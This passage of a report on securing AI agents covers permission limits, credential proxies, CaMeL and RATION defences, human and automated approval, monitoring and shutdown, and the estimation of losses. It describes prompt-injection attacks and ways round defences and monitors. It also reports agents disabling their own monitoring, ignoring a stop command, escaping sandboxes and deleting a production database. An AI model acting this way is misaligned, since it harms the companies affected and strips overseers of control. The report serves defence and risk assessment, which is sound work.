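Limits on arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, reduce some of the risk. A rule that payments may go only to existing suppliers makes a fraudulent payment less likely, while a $1,000 limit caps the size of each wrong payment. OpenAI recommends placing such controls as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system should enforce the limit.

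A fourth level is the amount of data a tool returns. If the invoice agent asks about one supplier and receives the whole ledger, a later injection could expose all of it. Returning only that supplier's record reduces the size of a leak, but the agent could still collect the ledger one record at a time. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

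An agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent. In a well-designed system, the sub-agent gets only those of its parent's permissions that it needs for that part, so a sub-agent that reads invoices has no access to payments. This limits the loss if the sub-agent goes wrong. The sub-agent should also inherit its parent's restrictions. Otherwise, an agent that is restricted because it has read untrusted content could start a new sub-agent to do what it may not do itself.

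### Credentials, proxies and outbound traffic

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover a specific resource and action. GitHub already offers something close to this, with tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. The narrow scope limits the damage an agent can do, and the short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. But an hour-long token with the same powers would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. OpenAI also warns that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, so the company using the agent has to revoke access separately.

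*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes giving an agent a small set of baseline permissions and leasing it more on request. In the paper's example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading a repository and up to 20 for writing to one. Each lease draws on a budget that refills slowly, and repeated requests use more of it. A fixed ceiling prohibits the agent from combining all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Properties from expired leases still count, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

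In a simulated attack on this design, an injected instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository a minute. The budget limits the size of the loss by blocking the agent's request for a ninth repository. The agent loses access to the first eight about ten minutes later. The ceiling makes a loss less likely by blocking the agent's attempt to publish the code. However, the parameters are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that a working version would let ordinary tasks through.

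A proxy can keep credentials away from the agent altogether. Clinton describes how this works in remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks:

1. The agent runs in a temporary, isolated environment that contains no connector credentials.
2. It sends a request for a connector, such as the company's document store, to a proxy outside that environment.
3. The proxy adds the real credential and forwards the request.

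With no connector token in the agent's reach, an attacker who takes over the agent is less likely to steal credentials, and the agent is less likely to find a token and use it for something else, as in the PocketOS case. This does not stop harmful requests that the connector permits, because the proxy supplies the credential for those too.

A second proxy can restrict outbound traffic with an egress allowlist, so that the agent's environment can reach only destinations the company has chosen. Nothing inside the environment can change the list. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, which is fair for data theft, since a hijacked agent can't contact the attacker's server directly. The allowlist doesn't help against an injection that deletes records or proposes a false payment, because those effects happen at approved destinations. Stolen data can also leave through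 an approved channel. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if the agent may send email, an injected instruction can have it write a plausible message with the data inside. The allowlist makes a leak less likely, but how much less depends on what the approved destinations accept.

### Separating reading from acting

All these restrictions still allow one model to read strangers' text and choose what to do next. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the two jobs between two models, and in 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

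1. A privileged model receives the clerk's request to propose payment for today's invoices. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, without seeing any email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as an invoice number or an amount.
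4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin.
5. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. The policy might accept a bank account number from the supplier record and refuse one from an email.

Hidden text telling the agent to send payroll records can't add that step to the plan, but it can still corrupt a value the plan uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, from data flow, meaning the values those actions use. Dividing the models protects control flow, while protecting data flow depends on the tags and policies.

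*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows how a plain two-model design can leak private notes. The plan sends the quarantined model's reply, and an injection makes that model quote the notes in the reply. Tags can block this reply, but tags that track only data don't protect every plan. If the invoice agent's plan pays or holds an invoice depending on whether the email mentions a dispute, the email's sender can choose the outcome without supplying any value that reaches the payment tool.

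Foerster and colleagues met a similar problem when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and much else. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in CaMeL's original text-based tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still lead it to their website by drawing a fake cookie banner, which it clicked as part of a legitimate plan.

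Several successors try to keep the separation with fewer drawbacks, or extend it. CaMeLoT adds checks on the plan before it runs. *Twin Agent* (2026) drops the fixed plan and lets the reading agent pass short hints to the acting agent. This is more flexible but provides no formal guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents, where text planted in one agent's database can influence another agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related system, offers a sound guarantee for agents that generate and run arbitrary code.

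The separation lowers the likelihood of a successful injection, sometimes to almost nothing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. It also calls CaMeL's task performance comparable, which is generous given that Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on the same benchmark at 67%. They blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky.

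### RATION: limits on the whole run

An agent can do serious harm without taking any forbidden action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the service down. Similarly, an invoice agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment could propose forty wrong payments of $900, putting $36,000 at risk, and all forty would pass if each were checked separately.

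RATION, which Du and colleagues released in October 2026, adds limits on what accumulates during a task. It works in five steps:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as account review or payments. For each category, the system records which tools normal runs used, how many calls they made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted a third party, and how much text the model processed.
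2. The system sets a threshold for each of the three quantities at the 95th percentile of past runs. If 95 out of 100 runs made 12 tool calls or fewer, the threshold is 12.
3. When a new request arrives, a model assigns it to a category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient, at most $200 per transfer or no more than three emails.
4. Ordinary software checks every call the agent proposes. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list.
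5. If a call would cross a threshold, the software holds it and tells the agent to reread the request and reconsider. The threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value, and the agent may propose the same call again.

The stated limits are firm, but an agent that insists can continue past a threshold. Each time it does, the threshold rises, for example from 12 calls to 18, then 27, then about 40, so the gaps between interruptions grow longer. The thresholds are flexible because about one normal run in twenty will exceed any given threshold, and a firm stop would end legitimate work. However, an attacker may have misled the agent that is being asked to reconsider. Du and colleagues suggest referring the decision to the user where one is available.

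RATION reduced attack success on all four benchmarks used to test it. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 domains and uses attacks written by an autonomous agent. On DTap, attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three benchmarks, attack success fell to 1.4% or less.

The attacker still succeeded in 16.5% of attacked runs, or about one in six. If an agent met 30 such attacks in a year and nothing else stopped them, about five would succeed. The figure does not measure how often attacks will happen or how much damage each would do. It is also an average over very different kinds of work. RATION reduced attack success to 4.0% in customer service and 10.3% in finance, but only to 35.3% in coding and 39.4% in medicine, so a hospital should not plan around the average.

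Du and colleagues ran DTap with GPT-5.4 but used the older GPT-4.1 for the other three benchmarks, where the figures were low. On two of those three, GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every attack without any defence, so RATION would have had little to improve. The low figures show that RATION can protect a weaker model, but a company with a newer one may gain much less against attacks of that kind.

Most of the protection came from the simplest rules. In DTap's telecom tasks, limits taken from the request cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of permitted tools cut it to 6.4%. The behavioural thresholds did not reduce it further. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the thresholds lowered attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. A company that can't collect enough past runs to set thresholds can still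 get most of the benefit by limiting agents to what users ask for.

Du and colleagues also let attackers study RATION and refine each attack over as many as 200 runs. In the telecom tasks, this raised attack success from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successful refined attacks altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. One altered description made the agent report a $75.89 bill as $80.00. RATION could not have caught this because it checks tool calls, not the agent's written answers. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced attack success to 1.2%, even after the attackers adapted again.

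Some of RATION's rules make harm less likely, and others limit its size. Naming the recipient makes a leak less likely, a total spending limit reduces the cost of a leak, and the thresholds mostly limit how far an unusual run goes before something interrupts it.

### What the restrictions cost

Du and colleagues ran the same tests on 13 other defences. The table shows five of them, with attack success and the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

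| Defence | DTap: attack success | DTap: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter (fixes the tool list before the agent reads anything) | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 20.5% | 62.5% | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| Progent (rules on tools and arguments) | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
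| DRIFT (rules that adapt during the task) | 29.2% | 67.5% | 5.4% | 36.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Security is of little use in an agent that completes no tasks. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, which a tool list or plan fixed at the start does not allow. Matching invoices to purchase orders is much more predictable, so strict restrictions should lower the invoice agent's completion rate less than these figures suggest. The comparison comes from RATION's developers, who had to reimplement some of the competing systems and, on DTap, used a version of CaMeL that only approximates the original's data tracking. The AgentDyn completion rates also have margins of error of up to 12 points.

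Some of the lost work comes from false denials. Under the elastic design, a session that has read both private data and untrusted content cannot publish anything, which also blocks a developer with a good reason to move private code into a public repository. An attacker could also halt legitimate tasks by making the agent use up its budget.

These defenses also add delay. CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. This hardly matters for overnight invoice processing, but it would annoy a customer waiting in a chat window. On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION processed about a third more text than an undefended agent, and Progent processed more than two and a half times as much.

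People also work around controls that get in their way. Clinton warns that refusing requests leads employees to adopt agents in secret, where the company can't monitor them and usually can't switch them off. OpenAI makes the same point about controls that obstruct legitimate work. Neither measures how often this happens, but it could cancel the benefit of restricting permissions, since none of the restrictions described here apply when an employee pastes supplier emails into a personal chatbot. OpenAI's partial remedy is to tell people which control blocked them and what would justify an exception. The company should also record how many blocked actions were legitimate, because frequent false denials are an early sign that people will look for another tool.

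### The invoice agent with fewer permissions

Most of the invoice agent's excess access is cheap to remove.

| Permission | New limit | Main effect on risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Invoices mailbox only | Fewer people can send it instructions, so injection is less likely | Probably none, once someone has checked its year-end work |
| Read ledger | Supplier accounts only, one supplier per query | Smaller leaks, with no payroll data | Slower work across many suppliers |
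| Send email | Fixed replies to addresses in the supplier records | Leaks and unapproved commitments are less likely | A clerk must send any unusual reply |
| Propose payment | Payee and bank account from the supplier record, with a daily total | Redirected payments are less likely, and a run of errors costs less | New suppliers and changes of bank wait for a person |

The first two changes require removing the agent from the finance team's group. Fixed replies deal with the payroll leak, and also with the price rise, because the agent can't use them to accept new terms. Software should also generate the payment reference from the invoice number, so that the agent can't use the reference to pass on data.

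The agent can still misread a credit note as a bill or propose paying a genuine supplier twice, without exceeding any of these limits. It can't do its task without the permission that makes these errors possible, so someone has to check the payments it proposes.

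## Human approval, monitoring and the ability to stop an agent

A company can deal with the payment errors the invoice agent can still make by having a person approve payments, watch the agent's activity and stop it when something goes wrong. An assessor should not count these safeguards as reducing the risk until someone has measured how well they work.

### What needs approval, and what the reviewer must see

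OpenAI advises companies to put explicit boundaries around production changes, movements of sensitive data, and significant external or financial actions, most of which are hard to undo. Saving a draft is easy to undo, so it rarely needs approval, but sending one often does. Clinton recommends that an agent that handles email and also reads web search results only create drafts, and that a person review anything sent outside the company. An agent that has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two also needs this kind of supervision.

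The reviewer has to see what the action will do, which resource it will change and where any money or data will go. Many approval prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 incident reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, and the reviewer can't tell which will happen from the command alone.

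When a clerk is asked to approve a payment, ordinary software should fetch the details shown on the approval screen and flag any that differ from the company's records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat a thief's false claims.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms now pause before consequential actions, present structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person, who can approve, reject or correct the action. For example, a clerk could correct the amount when the supplier is right.

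### How often people approve, and what they catch

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine a whole plan more carefully than one command in a long series.

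Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for automated approval, which it sells, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Even so, a clerk who approves payments all day is more like the testers late in a session than those at the start.

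People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its instructions. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised requests they saw.

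A third group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unauthorised ones. They blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions. More likely, they judged whether an action seemed helpful rather than whether anyone had authorised it. An approval screen could help by showing the limits of the task, for instance that no purchase order covers this payment. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the reviews work.

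Neither study's catch rate is a reliable estimate for a particular clerk, because the two studies differ so much. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unauthorised. Anthropic hid one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to a payment queue.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward all code. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct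 measure of its quality.

Developers' own accounts help explain the pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Just under half of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. But 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people may still pay attention to rare, plainly serious prompts.

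Attentive reviewers can still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find.

Sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions never reached the reviewer. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue, so the percentages are only illustrative. The simulation also showed how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one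 malicious request among dozens of harmless ones.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), five models caused no harm in replayed incidents when a user had to confirm their actions. The user was simulated, so the result shows what approval can achieve with a dependable reviewer, but it is little evidence of how well approval works when the reviewer is a busy employee.

Suppose the clerk has 200 payments to approve each day. Ordinary software could compare each one with its purchase order, delivery record and supplier record, and find that 185 match. The clerk could approve those as a batch, after checking the total and a sample, and spend most of the time on the other 15. The clerk would still approve some errors in the batch, such as a duplicate invoice with its own matching paperwork, so the company would need to measure how many errors are missed in both groups.

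A lack of complaints cannot replace that measurement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test requests in the queue and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. The audit can use planted requests too.

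### When a model gives the approval

Several coding agents now send permission requests to a second model instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing those in the current project. A classifier judges the rest, first with a fast check that leans towards blocking, then with a slower check of whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier with its explanations, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the classifier directly. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

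Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier approved 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a code submission does not authorise the agent to overwrite the submission's history.

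Automated checkers make far more errors when the user's instructions are vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one task, the agent was told to delete old files from a range of projects, but not that it should delete only the user's own. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

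| Test of automated approval | Unacceptable actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code, limits unstated, then stated | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Same test: Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
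| Same test: Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Switching to a stronger checking model did not reliably help, so a company would do better to write down what each task permits. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences stating those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a company's own instructions will have gaps.

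A checker also makes better decisions when it can see what a command does. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an approving model, and reverses the command if the model rejects it. In tests with harmful code hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The system can reverse changes to files, but not an email sent during a trial run.

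For plainly dangerous commands, automated approval seems clearly better than a person clicking through prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the testers caught six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful reviewer who sees only a few serious requests might add much more, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

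With automated approval, people also check on the agent less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Any mistake the classifier misses can therefore continue for longer before a person sees it, unless the agent is also monitored in some other way.

### Recording an action and preventing it

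A log of an agent's actions doesn't stop any of them. It helps someone notice a problem, work out what happened and repair the damage. OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect, which for one of the invoice agent's payments might look like this:

| Record | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The clerk who started the day's run | To establish whose authority the agent was using |
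| Which agent | The invoice agent's service account and model version | To separate its actions from those of staff and other agents |
| Task | Match today's invoices and propose payment | To judge whether the action was part of the job |
| Action | Propose $4,200 to a named supplier's recorded bank account | To identify the resource and destination |
| Approval | The clerk's decision, its time and what the screen showed | To tell a missing check from a failed one |
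| Result | Payment queued, blocked or sent | To tell an attempt from a completed effect |

The log can itself become a risk if it copies everything the agent reads. OpenAI advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content. Clinton notes that Claude Cowork includes prompt text in its log stream by default, so a company should settle its privacy and retention rules before turning the stream on.

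Monitoring prevents harm only if a person or system acts on the findings. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. Pausing can prevent further actions but does not undo earlier ones.

The amount of damage before a stop depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to respond:

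changes made = changes per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If an agent makes 30 changes a minute and nobody notices a problem for 20 minutes, it will have made 600 changes. If finding the right person and stopping the agent takes another five minutes, the total is 750. Even at three minutes each, checking and repairing the first 600 would take 30 hours.

Normal security response times are much too slow for an agent that makes 30 changes a minute. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident involving an insider. In that time, the agent could make about 2.9 million changes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process on its internal systems if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The agent could still make 900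 changes in those 30 minutes.

A company can also slow the agent down. At three changes a minute, the agent can make 60 changes during the 20-minute delay instead of 600, and overnight invoice processing may not need to go faster. An automatic pause after every 50 changes limits the damage even if nobody is watching.

None of this would have helped PocketOS, whose agent needed only one request to delete the production database. A company needs to block such an action, require approval for it or delay its effect. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives customers time to notice and reverse a mistake. The firm with the invoice agent could likewise hold approved payments until the end of the day, so an alert at noon could still stop a payment approved that morning.

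OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's account should therefore not be able to edit logs, change alert thresholds or turn off the monitor, and the company should send each record straight to a system the agent can't alter.

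### Stopping the agent

An agent may not stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A reliable stop has to work through the software that runs the agent and the systems that accept its requests, whether or not the model obeys.

Ending a task and revoking its credentials are separate operations because different systems control them. A sub-agent or a thief could go on using a token that outlives the task. Revoking the token prevents new requests to the service that accepts it, but work the service has already accepted may continue. If the invoice agent has queued 40 false payments, neither operation removes them from the queue. Responders therefore need to:

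1. End the task and any sub-agents it started.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials at every service that accepts them, including tokens already issued.
3. Cancel queued payments, scheduled messages and other effects that have not yet happened.
4. Check the services' own logs to confirm that activity has stopped.

A full shutdown is sometimes unnecessary. Clinton recommends planning three levels of shutdown in advance: turning off write operations on one connector, removing access for one group of users, and disabling all connectors. After a run of wrong payments, the company could withdraw the agent's permission to propose payments but let it keep matching invoices. If nobody knows the cause, a full stop is safer. OpenAI also wants each production agent to have a written plan covering who responds, how they stop the agent and what must happen before it resumes, and wants drills held before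 the agent gets broad autonomy.

A fast response can recover some losses. A bank may be able to return a payment, and a backup can restore a deleted record. But if the agent has emailed payroll data to a stranger, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't confirm that every copy is gone. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a salary or home address secret again. For disclosures like these, the assessor should credit only the safeguards that act before the data leaves.

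## Estimating the risk that remains

The company has cut the invoice agent's permissions, arranged for a clerk to approve its payments and planned how to stop it. The head of accounts payable still has to decide whether the agent is likely to stay within the tolerance of $20,000 a year in wrong payments. That decision requires estimates of how often each scenario will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost, and severity scores provide neither.

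### Frequency and size

One of the most established methods for making such estimates is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses the risk of a defined scenario as a frequency and an amount of money. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), which builds on FAIR, derives the frequency from two inputs:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

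expected annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss per event

Threat event frequency is how often something happens that could cause the loss, such as a hostile email reaching the agent. Susceptibility is the share of those events that get past every safeguard and become losses.

The method works for ordinary mistakes as well as threats from attackers if the assessor counts each task as an opportunity for a mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, similarly multiplies severity by probability and by usage. An internal bot that occasionally summarises a document has far fewer chances to fail than a fleet of customer-service agents, even if both run on the same model.

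A loss includes more than the missing money. FAIR separates primary losses, such as staff time, from secondary losses, such as fines, which follow only some events. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) works through a scenario in which poisoned data biases a ranking algorithm. Lost productivity costs $1,000 to $8,000. Fines and court judgments follow in 60% to 100% of cases and cost $4,000 to $14,000. For a redirected payment, the assessor would add up the money the bank can't recover, the time staff spend on the problem and any late fees the unpaid supplier charges.

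### How often attacks succeed

Until late 2025, developers often tested defences against prompt injection on a fixed list of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

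In the automated attacks, software proposed hostile text, scored how close each version came to succeeding, and revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following that request. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching or a similar defence, Spotlighting, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Against a model trained to resist injection, the adaptive search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. The most effective of four detection filters still let through 71% of attacks. Many successful attacks looked harmless, such as a supposed company policy requiring the agent to delete a tracking file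 whenever it rescheduled a meeting.

The human testers broke every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the testers succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as a success if anyone in the group eventually found a way through, so most individual attempts may well have failed.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) concluded that fixed examples are "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses". That is right if the aim is to test whether a defence is robust. But the 90% figure doesn't predict whether the average hostile email will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. A thief emailing an invoices mailbox learns much less from each failed attempt.

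Newer models resist injection much better, at least in the tests their developers report. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude models. The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 and the two Fable and Mythos models, but may not have used the same test for all of them.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1, then 10, then 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
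| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Same test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Same test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Same test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

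VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, and The Decoder reported the others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) is the newest with a comparison. It shows Opus 5.5 doing as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, though Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying. An assessor should therefore look for the setting closest to the company's own agent instead of copying a single rate from a system card. For the invoice agent, that would be a test of an agent reading email through a connector.

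Comparable figures for GPT and Gemini models are harder to find. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks through connectors, without results for repeated attempts. Google had published no injection rates for Gemini 3.x. Both companies have since released newer models, and their customers should ask for success rates by setting and by number of attempts. When a rate is missing, the assessor has to allow for a wider range, although the model is not necessarily weak.

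### Out-of-bounds conduct without an attacker

An agent that resists injection well may still exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic tests for this by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

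Mythos 5 had the worst of those three results, but when the model was new, Anthropic reported that it had the best score so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. A company therefore needs separate estimates for the two kinds of failure.

The model may also have reached outside the sandbox in scenarios not counted in the 3.1%. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. An assessor whose main worry is exposure of data outside the sandbox should use that range instead of the 3.1%.

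These rates apply only when the sandbox has a hole and there is something tempting beyond it. In FAIR's terms they are susceptibilities, so the company still has to estimate how often its agent will encounter such an opening. Suppose a coding agent encounters one 20 times a year, an invented figure. At 3.1% it would misuse the opening about 0.6 times a year, and at 39% nearly eight times. The company can lower this number by closing holes and keeping credentials out of reach. It can also describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, have a second model check actions before they run, and give the agent a way to report weaknesses. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures of this kind made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

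Rates from other settings differ greatly. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions monitored during internal use.

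The internal figure reflects conditions closer to everyday office work, but it is a rate per completion. A completion is one response from the model, and a task may need dozens. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 50 completions would have about a 0.5% chance of including such a workaround. An assessor who treated the published rate as a rate per task would underestimate the frequency fifty-fold for such a task.

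### Repeated attempts and clean tests

If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

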